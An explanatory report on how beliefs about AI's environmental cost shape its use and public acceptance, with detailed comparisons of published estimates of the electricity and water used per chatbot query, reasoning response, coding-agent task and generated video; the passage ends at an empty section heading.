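# How Perceptions of AI's Environmental Cost Affect Its Use and Acceptance

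## What is measured, what is perceived and what counts as adoption

The environmental cost of artificial intelligence (AI) is the electricity and water used, and the greenhouse gases emitted, in building and running AI systems. Since chatbots came into wide use in the early 2020s, researchers and companies have published many estimates of that cost, often for a single question to a chatbot. The estimates differ widely, and public concern has risen over the same period. Some people now give the environment as a reason for avoiding AI, some institutions consider it when they buy AI services, and some towns oppose the data centres where the systems run. Whether beliefs about the cost cause these reactions is a separate question from how large the cost is. Answering it requires terms from both engineering and survey research.

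### What happens when a chatbot answers

Here, a query, or prompt, means one request to an AI system and the answer it returns. The systems are mostly large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then produce text. The learning stage is called training, and running the trained model to answer queries is called inference.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word.

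The model first processes the whole conversation so far in one pass, then generates its answer one token at a time, with another pass for each new token. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, measured the two stages separately on 10,000 conversations that ended with the user saying thank you. By their fitted equations, each extra token generated took about 35 times as much energy as each extra token processed as input. They ran a small open model on one chip, with one conversation at a time, so the exact ratio won't carry over to a commercial service that handles many users at once. Long answers probably still use more energy than long questions there. Across five models of one family, the larger ones used more energy and also tended to generate longer replies.

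Users can't see all the computing behind a reply. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI counts the hidden tokens from those steps as output. A one-line reply may therefore have taken far more computing than users would guess from its length.

The computing happens on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in a data centre, which is a building or part of a building full of computers. The chips turn electricity into heat. Many slow down to avoid damage when they get too hot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Cooling therefore has to keep pace with the computing.

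Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, recommends following the heat to understand how data centres are cooled. Air or liquid carries heat away from the computers, and in many data centres a second circuit of chilled water then carries it to equipment outdoors. That equipment largely determines how much water the cooling uses. In an open cooling tower, warm water falls through moving air and part of it evaporates, removing heat. A dry cooler blows outside air over sealed pipes and evaporates no water, but it has historically needed more electricity, so operators could often save one resource only by using more of the other. Newer liquid-cooled chips that tolerate warmer coolant may ease that trade-off. Masanet also warns that "closed-loop" does not necessarily mean "no water", because a sealed indoor circuit can still pass its heat to a tower that evaporates water outside.

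Data centres get most of their electricity from a power grid, though some operators now generate their own. Many power stations burn gas or coal, which releases carbon dioxide. Many also boil water to drive turbines and use more water to cool the steam. So a query can have effects both at the data centre and at distant power stations.

### Units and boundaries

A watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used in one hour at a rate of one watt. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 200 Wh in five hours. News articles about data centres usually report power (megawatts or gigawatts), while those about queries usually report energy (watt-hours). Readers can compare the two only if they know how long the power is used.

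Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. If the computers use half of the total, as in the Congressional Research Service's illustration of a small facility, the PUE is 2. If the PUE is 1.2, as in the example in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, each kilowatt-hour (1,000 Wh) of computing requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling, fans, pumps and wiring losses. PUE measures only the building's overhead, so replacing every server with one that uses half the electricity might not improve it.

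Terminology causes the most confusion with water, where "use" can mean either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes from a source, including what it later returns. Consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return. The US Geological Survey's *Water use terminology* describes power stations that pass river water through their heat exchangers once and then release it, warmer. These stations withdraw a lot of water but consume little of it. National averages cited in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) put withdrawal for US electricity as a whole at about fourteen times consumption. Experts also define consumption in different ways, and Grubert, Rogers and Sanders found in *Consistent Terminology and Reporting Are Needed to Describe Water Quantity Use* that fairly minor changes to the definition could halve the reported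 amount.

On-site water cools the data centre itself, usually through a cooling tower. Off-site water is used to generate its electricity, for example at a gas-fired plant. Some papers, including *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026), borrow labels from carbon accounting and call these Scope 1 and Scope 2, with Scope 3 for the water used to make the equipment. On-site water is typically drinking water from the town's supply, whereas power stations mostly use water that isn't drinkable. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) finds that many published totals don't account for this difference.

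Masanet sets out the arithmetic that connects these terms. It needs one more ratio, water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres a data centre uses on site for each kilowatt-hour of computing:

- on-site water = computing electricity × WUE
- off-site water = computing electricity × PUE × litres per kilowatt-hour generated

In a hypothetical data centre with a WUE of 1 and a PUE of 1.2, on a grid that consumes 3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, one kilowatt-hour of computing uses 1 litre of water on site and 3.6 litres off site. A company that reports only cooling water would publish 1 litre and a researcher who counts both would publish 4.6, and both figures would be correct.

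They have drawn different system boundaries, which define what an estimate counts. The same choice arises for energy. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, counted the AI chips, their host computers, reserve machines and the building's overhead. They left out training, the outside network and the user's own phone or laptop. The active AI chips accounted for 58 per cent of the energy counted, so a study of the same queries that included only those chips would have reported little more than half as much. Reserve machines belong in the estimate because they draw power even while idle. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume in their main scenario that an idle AI server draws 20 per cent of its rated maximum power.

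Two estimates with the same boundary can still differ. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, point to the choice of average and the accounting rules for emissions. If nine of ten queries use 1 unit of energy each and the tenth uses 91, the median is 1 and the mean is 10. Location-based accounting uses the emissions of the local grid, while market-based accounting gives a company credit for the clean power it buys. Based on figures reported by Elsworth and colleagues, Google's location-based emissions per kilowatt-hour in 2024 were more than three times its market-based ones.

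### Cost, belief, concern and behaviour

Everything so far concerns measured cost, which is the figure that instruments or calculations give for a stated boundary. Perceived environmental cost is what a person believes AI use costs the environment, whether or not that matches the measured cost. Concern is how much that belief troubles them, and behaviour is what they then do. People routinely confuse these, as when a commentator treats a poll about concern as proof that people are giving up chatbots.

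Two students might both believe that a chatbot query uses a glass of water. One thinks that amount is trivial, but stops using the chatbot a month later because its answers were poor. The other is upset about the water use, but keeps using the chatbot every day because her course more or less requires it. They perceive the same cost but differ in how much it concerns them, and anyone who looked only at usage would wrongly conclude that the student who stopped was the more concerned.

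*From Perception to Action* (2026), a small survey of chatbot users, asked separately how aware people felt, how much energy they thought a query took, how concerned they were and whether they would accept limits on use. The answers were not consistent with one another, which is a good reason to ask all four questions and to be cautious about surveys that asked only one.

The reasons people give in surveys may differ from what drove their behaviour. Telling an interviewer that AI is bad for the planet is more respectable than admitting one never learned to use it. The survey measures are also new. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compared a university's own chatbot with ChatGPT, found no validated scale for sustainable chatbot use and used three new items, covering the length of messages, thoughts about energy consumption and whether a given task merits the tool. Writing new items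 was reasonable, but one of them concerns thoughts and the other two concern choices about use, so a combined score could rise because people think about energy more often, even if they use the chatbot exactly as before.

### Three decisions inside adoption

Adoption covers whether to use AI, how much to use it and which model to use. Organisations make these decisions when they choose whether to buy licences, how widely to hand them out and which model to set as the default.

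A belief about environmental cost can change any one of these without changing the others. A teacher who reads that long answers take more energy than short ones may start asking her chatbot for shorter lesson plans, but she has no reason to stop using it or switch to another. If she had read instead that large models take more energy than small ones, she might have switched models and kept asking for long lesson plans.

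*Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?* (2026) examines how children reason about AI's environmental impact. The children used a chatbot that displayed an estimate of water, carbon dioxide and electricity after each answer. After seeing the estimates for an algebra question, a boy called Miles told the chatbot to answer in one word. The estimates fell, and his group concluded that wordy answers were the problem and kept experimenting with prompts. Another group using the same tool concluded that hard questions use more resources than easy ones. People who hold the first theory will ask for shorter answers, while those who hold the second may use the chatbot only for simple questions. Children exploring a classroom tool are weak evidence about what adults do at work, but the example shows that displaying these estimates can change how people use a chatbot without stopping them from using it.

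Eco-feedback is information about resource use that people see while they use a product. In *GPTFootprint*, Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025) built an eco-feedback side panel for ChatGPT that converts energy use into hours of running a light bulb and water use into cups.

The three decisions also differ in how they affect the measured environmental impact. In the tests by Delavande and colleagues, model size affected energy use more than answer length did. Someone who sends the same number of queries but switches to a much smaller model could therefore save more energy than someone who only shortens the replies. If a survey asks only "Have you cut down on AI for environmental reasons?", the first person would answer "no". Many users never choose a model because the app or their employer sets it for them, so their beliefs about model size can't affect which model they use.

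### Why use can rise while acceptance falls

Legitimacy means public acceptance that an activity is entitled to go ahead and that those who decide on it are entitled to do so. It applies to a company that wants to build a data centre and to the council that approves the plan. Usage figures don't measure legitimacy, because people can consistently use a service and oppose new infrastructure for it, as when a commuter drives to work every day but votes against a new motorway.

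Use of AI and acceptance of it can differ widely because the benefits and burdens often fall on different people. Users get an answer within seconds, wherever they live, and their own share of the burden is small. People near a data centre may face new power lines, demands on the town's water or dirtier air, whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that most individual chatbot messages use little energy, but that there are real local problems where companies build fast. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 50 million in 2023 to roughly 1 billion in June 2026. This growth is evidence that people find the product useful, but not that they accept how the industry gets its power or who decided where the data centres go.

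Disclosure means that the company running the system publishes energy, water or emissions figures. It is relevant to the second half of the definition because a resident might tolerate a data centre's water use but still object that nobody would say how much water it used.

### From a published figure to a changed decision

The idea that perceived environmental cost affects the use and acceptance of AI depends on a chain of events. Someone publishes a figure, and it spreads through news stories, social media and classrooms. People who come across it believe it, which makes them worry. They then change their use of AI or their politics, for instance by opposing a data centre or backing a disclosure law.

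Each link needs its own evidence. A count of articles can show that a figure spread, but not whether readers took it in. To test belief, a researcher can ask people to guess the environmental impact of a query. Polls can measure worry. Measuring behaviour requires usage records or, better, an experiment in which a random half of users see the figure. Political evidence comes from votes, permits and what people say at public hearings, though objectors may care more about noise or electricity bills than about any figure for a query.

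The share of people affected shrinks quickly between seeing a figure and acting on it. If half of a population sees a figure, half of those people believe it, half of the believers worry and half of the worried change what they do, only about 6 people in 100 act. These proportions are invented, but they show how a figure could be well known and still have little effect on use. The same 6 in 100 would matter much more at a planning meeting, where a few dozen determined residents can be enough to affect the outcome.

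Causation may also run the other way. An abstract in *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (2026), from a workshop on low-carbon computing, cites a finding by Laachach and Sadiku-Dushi that people who are more aware of AI's environmental impact use generative AI less intensively. Awareness could reduce use, but the same pattern would appear if people who already dislike AI paid more attention to bad news about it while heavy users avoided such news. The abstract proposes a survey that separates use for fun from use out of necessity. This is a sensible refinement because, if belief does drive behaviour, the effect should be larger where users can easily give up AI. With a survey at a single point in time, it would still be hard to tell which came first.

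Masanet suspects that media and political attention to data centres' water use has both responded to published estimates and strongly motivated people to produce more of them. If so, estimates and worry could rise together for years even if few people ever believed a particular number.

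## How much electricity one query uses

A commercial server works on many queries at once and its power supply measures only the total electricity used, so every published figure for one query comes from dividing up a larger total. Outside researchers usually work bottom-up, starting from one server. They divide the power it draws by the number of tokens it produces per second, then multiply by the number of tokens in an answer. A company can also work top-down, by adding up the metered energy of all the machines behind a product and dividing by the number of queries.

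In 2025 both methods gave roughly 0.3 Wh for an ordinary text query, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about two minutes. That is a tenth of the best-known figure from 2023. The 2025 figure is probably about right for a short chatbot exchange, but it's a poor guide to the electricity used by coding agents, long reasoning or video.

### Bottom-up: one server and its tokens

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, set out the bottom-up calculation in detail. All of them work for Microsoft, and the journal *Joule* published the study in 2026. Without a term they add for future efficiency gains, their formula is:

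- energy per query = server power × PUE ÷ tokens per second × tokens in the answer

Their standard server holds eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and draws at most 10.2 kW. Busy servers average about 70 per cent of their maximum, or about 7.1 kW here. A PUE of 1.2, near the middle of the range they use, raises that to about 8.6 kW, or 8,600 joules per second. In one benchmark, a server like this running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, generated 2,050 tokens per second across all the queries it was handling. Each token therefore used about 4.2 joules, and an answer of 300 tokens used about 1,250 joules, or 0.35 Wh (one watt-hour is 3,600 joules).

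The study lists a second benchmark with the same model, the same kind of server and the same prompt and answer lengths. It measured a different speed, 3,662 tokens per second, presumably because the software or settings differed. The same arithmetic then gives 0.20 Wh, so a careful estimator could publish either number.

Oviedo and colleagues deal with this by running the calculation 10,000 times with randomly drawn answer lengths, server power and PUE. They pooled the results for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because they think leading commercial models are about that large. The median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the simulated queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The calculation assumes that processing the user's prompt takes almost no electricity. Counting a 500-token prompt in full changed the median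 by less than 7 per cent, but the researchers warn that the assumption fails for very long inputs.

### Top-down: a fleet and its prompts

Google's figure is based on measured power use, so it doesn't depend on an assumed number of tokens per second. Elsworth and colleagues listed every model behind the Gemini chatbot, including the small ones that classify and route prompts, and identified the machines running each one. They measured the electricity those machines used over a day or longer, added the building's overhead, and divided the total by the number of prompts in that period. For May 2025, they reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt, excluding training. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, their host processors and memory 0.06 Wh, and idle reserve machines and building overhead about 0.02 Wh each.

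The figure dropped to 0.10 Wh when recalculated the way many benchmarks do it, counting only the active AI chips and only the most efficient tenth of data centres.

This method's main advantage is that it reflects how busy the machines actually were. However, outsiders can't repeat it, and a single number for a whole product hides differences among its models and among its users.

### What moves the result

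Most of the disagreement between estimates comes from the number of tokens generated per second, which depends heavily on batching, or processing many queries together. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve every query in the batch. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the effect on a server with two GPUs and a 27-billion-parameter open model. When the request rate rose from one to sixteen per second, the server's output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens per second. Its power rose only from 1,185 to 1,375 watts, so the energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2.

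Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, tested 46 models and found that larger batches could cut energy per token three- to fivefold, though each user waits longer for each word. Microsoft's own summary of the *Joule* study compares a large AI service to a big airline that can keep its planes full. The comparison is fair, but it also means that a little-used model uses more energy per query, just as a half-empty plane uses more fuel per passenger.

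Benchmarks that skip batching give much higher numbers. Oviedo and colleagues list two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller Meta model. AI Energy Score ran queries one at a time and reported 1.72 Wh per query, while the ML.ENERGY benchmark from Chung's group used batches and reported 0.04 Wh. Answer lengths may account for some of this roughly fortyfold gap, but its size is a good reason to check how a test was run before using its result. AI Energy Score's designers had a legitimate aim, which was to compare models under identical conditions, but their result is misleading as an estimate of a commercial chatbot's energy use.

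Utilisation, the share of a machine's capacity that does useful work, matters over a day as well as within a second, because demand falls at night and companies keep spare machines for surges. Oviedo and colleagues add 31 per cent for uneven demand, networking and spare capacity when they calculate totals for a large service, but their 0.31 Wh figure doesn't include this addition.

Model size can matter as much as batching. For 300-token answers on H100 servers, the same study gives medians of 0.06 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B, 0.39 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.63 Wh for DeepSeek-R1. The total number of parameters is only a rough guide to energy use, because many recent models are "mixtures of experts" that use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Chung and colleagues compared a mixture with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, with a conventional model of 32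 billion. The conventional model used 3.56 times as much energy per token. A mixture's unused parameters still take up memory, so a very large one needs more chips, which reduces the energy saving. Newer chips also help. At matched speeds, Nvidia's B200 used a median of 35 per cent less energy than the H100 for language models.

A query's energy use rises roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median answer length from a typical 300 tokens to 5,000, the median energy use rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh. They think the higher figure is probably an underestimate because they assumed that servers maintain their speed on very long answers, which real servers often don't.

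### From 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh

The figure of about 3 Wh per query comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a commentary in *Joule*. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers. Running around the clock at 6.5 kW each, they would use 564 MWh a day. De Vries divided this by an estimated 195 million daily requests and got "at most, 2.9 Wh per request", not including cooling.

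The estimate came from a model of how much computing a query takes, not from metered servers, although it looks like a top-down calculation. According to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), the model assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output per query. That much output is about 1,500 words, far more than most chatbot replies.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, redid the estimate in February 2025 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. Its steps are easy to check:

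1. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter. OpenAI keeps the number secret, so Epoch AI assumed 100 billion. An answer of 500 tokens then takes 100 trillion operations.
2. An H100 can do nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second in theory. Epoch AI assumed it achieves a tenth of that in practice, so the answer takes about one second of one chip's time.
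3. With its share of the server and building, a chip can draw up to 1,500 watts. At 70 per cent of that, one second uses 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh.

The 10 per cent in the second step is the least certain number. Epoch AI supports it only indirectly, with the prices that competing firms charge to run open models. The organisation tried to overestimate rather than underestimate the energy, and estimates that other reasonable assumptions would give between 0.1 and 4 Wh.

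Four months later, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in parentheses in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post mostly about the future of AI, that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours". He didn't explain how the figure was calculated, what energy use it counted, or which models and kinds of query it covered. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the company's number but noted that it lacked a lot of detail.

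*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimated the energy use of 30 commercial models by combining public data on how fast the services respond with a statistical guess at the hardware behind them. In a comparison by Oviedo and colleagues, the paper's figure for a 300-token answer from GPT-4o is 0.42 Wh. For a long prompt to OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, the paper estimated more than 33 Wh. The method's weakness is that response speed measures how long one user waits, but the energy per query depends on how many other users share the machine.

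By late 2025 there were five figures between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues treat the others as support for their own 0.31, but the agreement gives less support than it appears to. Their estimate and Epoch AI's both assume the same kind of Nvidia server and the same 70 per cent power draw, so an error in either assumption would affect both estimates. Altman's number can't be checked. Google measured its figure, but on different chips and an undisclosed mix of models. Still, it is hard to get an estimate near 3 Wh for a short answer from a busy server without combining several pessimistic assumptions.

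Oviedo and colleagues also conclude that widely cited estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. This criticism is fair for figures that ignored batching and were then applied to commercial products. For example, the International Energy Agency's estimate of about 1.25 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B is about 20 times that of Oviedo and colleagues. The criticism is less fair to de Vries, who was describing an older model on older chips. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy use for the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. If that is right, de Vries's figure of 3 Wh may not have been a large overestimate for every chatbot of its time.

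### Reasoning, coding agents, images and video

These figures are all for fairly short text answers. Chung and colleagues found that ordinary conversation with reasoning switched off used an average of 184 joules per response (0.05 Wh), while problem-solving with reasoning switched on used 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh), counting only GPUs. The problem-solving answers were about ten times longer, and each token took more energy because longer answers use more memory, which leaves room for fewer in each batch. Together, these two effects made a 25-fold difference.

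Much of the 25-fold gap in energy use probably reflects what people ask for, rather than the reasoning setting itself. Luo and colleagues gave one model the same mathematics problems with reasoning on and off. Reasoning added 75 per cent to the tokens on competition problems and 21 per cent on an easier set, and energy use rose by similar amounts. Even with reasoning off, the model wrote about 6,000 tokens per competition problem. However, they ran one problem at a time, so their test would have missed the extra energy that smaller batches use.

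Electricity use is harder to estimate for coding agents, in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until a job is finished. Luo and colleagues ran 50 jobs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, and measured about 830 Wh per job. That is more than two thousand times the figure for a text query, but it does not represent a commercial service, because the server ran only one job at a time. Each job occupied the whole server for roughly 35 minutes. While the agent ran commands, the GPUs dropped from about 800 watts to 150, but the server's other processors stayed active and its total power generally remained high. The agent used 63 times as much energy per token as the same server did when busy with chat requests. At the busy rate, the same tokens would have taken about 13 Wh, though this ignores the extra computation needed to process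 a long history.

The main dispute is about that history. At each step, the agent sends the model everything that has happened so far. Providers store, or cache, the processed form of this text so that the model doesn't have to process it again, but the chip still has to read the stored version for every new token. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A typical request contained about 800 new tokens and 153,000 cached ones, and produced 389 tokens of output. Cached text made up 95 per cent of the nearly one billion tokens in the record.

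The token counts are exact, but the energy is modelled, and the estimates from the two models differ by a factor of 25. EcoLogits, an open-source estimator that bases its chip energy on output tokens alone, gives about 10 kWh for the ten weeks. The paper's own model includes the energy used to re-read the cache and gives about 250 kWh. These totals average 13 and 330 Wh per task over the engineer's 752 tasks.

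Neither estimate is very reliable. EcoLogits doesn't account for context, which can't be right for this kind of work. The other model was calibrated on requests about a hundred times shorter, and Vartziotis and colleagues put its results at or towards the high end of what is plausible. The true figure is probably between the two. Even by the low estimate, one task uses as much electricity as about forty ordinary chatbot queries, and by the high estimate it uses as much as about a thousand.

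The choice of model also changes the advice a user would get. Starting a new session for each task would save up to about 60 per cent under the cache-aware model, but nothing under EcoLogits.

Long documents also increase the electricity a query uses in an ordinary chatbot. Epoch AI estimated about 2.5 Wh for a query with 10,000 tokens of input and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000 tokens (roughly 200 pages). A follow-up question about the same document should use much less, since the model has already processed the text.

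Generating an image takes fairly little electricity. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review, cites a measurement of 1,141 joules of GPU energy (about 0.32 Wh) for one picture from the open model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which is about the same as a text query. According to Chung and colleagues, energy use varies by a factor of up to 20 among other image models, partly because some refine the picture in more steps.

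Generating video uses far more electricity than answering a text query. In the same tests, one clip took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules, or about 7 to 320 Wh. The most demanding model generated 129 frames in high definition. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) compared seven open models and found a wider range, from 0.14 Wh to more than 415 Wh per clip, because the models differed in size, clip length and number of steps. The average therefore depends on which models people use. *Measured from the feed* (2026) models that mix for 2026 and estimates 24.4 Wh of GPU energy per video, or about 100 Wh including a share of the service's other electricity use. By that estimate, making one short video uses as much electricity as sending about 300 text queries.

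### What a company's median leaves out

Google chose the median because a small number of prompts that are very long or go to rarely used models skew the average energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues argue that the mean would not represent a typical user and would fluctuate as these outliers changed. This is a reasonable defence of using the median to describe a typical prompt, but only the mean can be multiplied by the number of prompts to give total energy use.

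A billion queries at the *Joule* study's median of 0.31 Wh would use 0.31 GWh, but the study's total for a billion queries is 0.73 GWh. A 31 per cent allowance for spare capacity and networking explains part of the difference. The rest arises because some queries use much more electricity than the median, which raises the mean to about 0.56 Wh. If one query in ten is long, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, and the long queries account for about 60 per cent of it. The median would hardly change, because most queries would still be short.

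Google's median is also unusual. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models, and published the average for the one that serves the middle prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model answers 60 per cent of prompts at 0.24 Wh each, a larger one 30 per cent at 1 Wh, and a reasoning model 10 per cent at 10 Wh. The published figure would be 0.24 Wh, while the mean would be 1.44 Wh. If the company moved users from the large model to the small one, or doubled the energy of the reasoning model, the published figure would stay the same. But if a smaller model began serving the middle prompt, the figure could fall steeply, and this may explain part of the 33-fold drop. Google could settle this by publishing the mean alongside the median.

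Leaving out training is easier to defend, at least for one person deciding whether to send one more query, because the model already exists and another query adds nothing to the energy used to train it. But companies train models because they expect people to use them, so a fair estimate for all users should include some of that energy. Epoch AI puts the training of a model like GPT-4o at 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 50 GWh. Spread over nine months at a billion messages a day, this adds a little under 0.2 Wh to each message. The true share is larger because final training runs make up less than a quarter of the computing that developers use for research, as Ostrovsky reports. The same guide gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Including training might therefore double the figure for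 a short query, but the total would still be below the earlier figure of 3 Wh.

Market-based carbon accounting affects Google's emissions figure but not its watt-hours. The company reports 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per median prompt, after taking credit for the clean power it buys. If the emissions of the local grids were used instead, the figure for the same 0.24 Wh would be about 0.09 grams, including the share for making the hardware. Market-based figures follow an established standard, and buying clean power can help to get it built, but someone who lives near a gas-fired power station may reasonably find the higher number more relevant. The accounting method explains little of the 44-fold fall in emissions per prompt that Google reports for the year to May 2025, since cleaner electricity on this measure contributed a factor of only 1.4.

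### The estimates side by side

Figures for GPUs alone need scaling up before they can be compared with the other figures. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the GPUs used 55 to 59 per cent of the server's energy, so multiplying a GPU figure by about 1.7 gives the energy use of the whole server, excluding cooling.

| Figure | Date | Boundary | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request | October 2023 | Servers at full power; no cooling or training | de Vries |
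| About 0.3 Wh per GPT-4o query (500-token answer) | February 2025 | Server and building overhead; no training | Epoch AI |
| 0.42 Wh per GPT-4o query (300-token answer) | May 2025 | Modelled from response speed and inferred hardware | Jegham and colleagues |
| 0.34 Wh per average ChatGPT query | June 2025 | Not stated | Altman |
| 0.24 Wh per median Gemini text prompt | August 2025 | Chips, hosts, idle machines and building overhead; no training | Elsworth and colleagues |
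| 0.31 Wh per typical query; 3.91 Wh per long one | September 2025 (in *Joule*, 2026) | Busy server and building overhead; no spare machines or training | Oviedo and colleagues |
| 0.05 Wh per chat response; 1.3 Wh per reasoning response | January 2026 | GPUs only, large batches | Chung and colleagues |
| 7 to 320 Wh per video | January 2026 | GPUs only, open models | Chung and colleagues |
| About 0.6 Wh per free chatbot message | July 2026 | Includes a share of model development | Ostrovsky |
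| About 830 Wh per coding job | September 2026 | Whole server, one job at a time; no building overhead | Luo and colleagues |
| About 13 or 330 Wh per coding task | November 2026 | Modelled server and building overhead; no training or idle machines | Vartziotis and colleagues |
| About 100 Wh per video | November 2026 | Modelled total electricity divided by number of videos | *Measured from the feed* |

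## How much water one query uses

Nobody meters the water for a single query, so researchers and companies estimate it by multiplying the electricity the query uses by the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour. Any error in the electricity figure therefore carries over to the water figure. Published estimates range from 0.26 millilitres (mL), about five drops, to 519 mL, slightly more than a standard bottle, mostly because their electricity estimates differ. For an ordinary text query in 2025, the best-supported values are about 0.3 mL at the data centre and about 1 mL when power stations are included.

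### From watt-hours to millilitres

*Making AI Less "Thirsty"* combines on-site and off-site water in one formula:

- water per query = server energy × (on-site litres per kWh + PUE × off-site litres per kWh)

Some energy figures already include the building's overhead. PUE then moves to the on-site term, because the on-site factor covers only the computers' own electricity:

- water per query = total energy × (on-site litres per kWh ÷ PUE + off-site litres per kWh)

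Google's 0.24 Wh includes about 0.02 Wh of overhead, which Elsworth and colleagues subtract before they apply the on-site factor. Adding off-site water to their result requires the full 0.24 Wh, without multiplying by PUE.

The blogger hauntsaninja, who has worked at OpenAI since 2020, points out in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (2025) that the "Thirsty" paper's estimate for training GPT-3 applies power usage effectiveness (PUE) to an energy figure that already included it. This inflates the training water figure by about 17 per cent, which is much smaller than the other disagreements about water.

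One millilitre per watt-hour equals one litre per kilowatt-hour, so dividing a published water figure by the energy figure behind it gives the litres per kilowatt-hour that its makers assumed. The result often shows which water they counted.

### Cooling, weather and the grid

Evaporating a litre of water removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would evaporate about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. The data centres that run Google's language models average 1.15 litres, as expected for a company that relies heavily on evaporation.

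A cooling tower takes in more water than it evaporates. According to Li and colleagues, the water circulates three to ten times before minerals build up and the operator has to flush it out. With good-quality water, about 80 per cent of the intake evaporates. Other data centres use outside air for cooling and evaporate water only when that air is too hot, above roughly 29°C, or too dry. They generally use less water over a year, but they need most of it in the same few weeks.

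Closed-loop liquid cooling can bring on-site water use per kilowatt-hour close to zero. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 0.07 litres per kilowatt-hour at the French supercomputer Jean Zay, which cools its chips with warm water. The work described in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of what language models consume beyond their initial training, ran in a data centre with a closed loop and no evaporation. It consumed no water on site, but power stations consumed an estimated 15.9 million litres generating its electricity.

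Dry cooling needs extra electricity, which moves some of the water use to power stations. Suppose a data centre switches to dry cooling and stops evaporating 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, but its PUE rises from 1.1 to 1.2. At the US average of 3.14 litres for each kilowatt-hour generated, power stations consume an extra 0.31 litres. Total consumption still falls by more than 0.8 litres, but people living near the power stations may not see this as a saving because consumption there rises.

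Both factors change with place and time. A cooling tower evaporates more water in hot, humid weather, and the off-site factor depends on which power stations are running. Li and colleagues applied one energy figure, 4 Wh per request, to Microsoft's data centres around the world. They estimated that a request uses 7.6 mL of water in Texas, 29.9 mL in Arizona and 47.5 mL in Washington State. Microsoft expected a site under construction in India to use no cooling water, but a request there would still use 19.7 mL because generating electricity for the local grid uses water.

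Washington's result is high because water evaporates from the reservoirs behind its dams, and the method attributes that loss to the electricity. Masley, who thinks personal chatbot use is environmentally trivial, objects in the blog post *I might have found the specific way* that the same water would evaporate whether or not a data centre bought the power. Masley calculates that excluding this evaporation lowers Washington's figure from 47.5 mL to about 5.5 mL and the US average off-site factor by about half. The objection is right for someone deciding whether to send one more query, since using one more kilowatt-hour doesn't enlarge the reservoir, but an account of hydropower's effect on a river basin should include the evaporation.

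Cleaner electricity does not reliably use less water. Over five days in Virginia, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the grid's carbon emissions and its water consumption per kilowatt-hour. A company that moves computing to sunny hours to use solar power may also be running it when its cooling towers evaporate the most water.

### The published estimates

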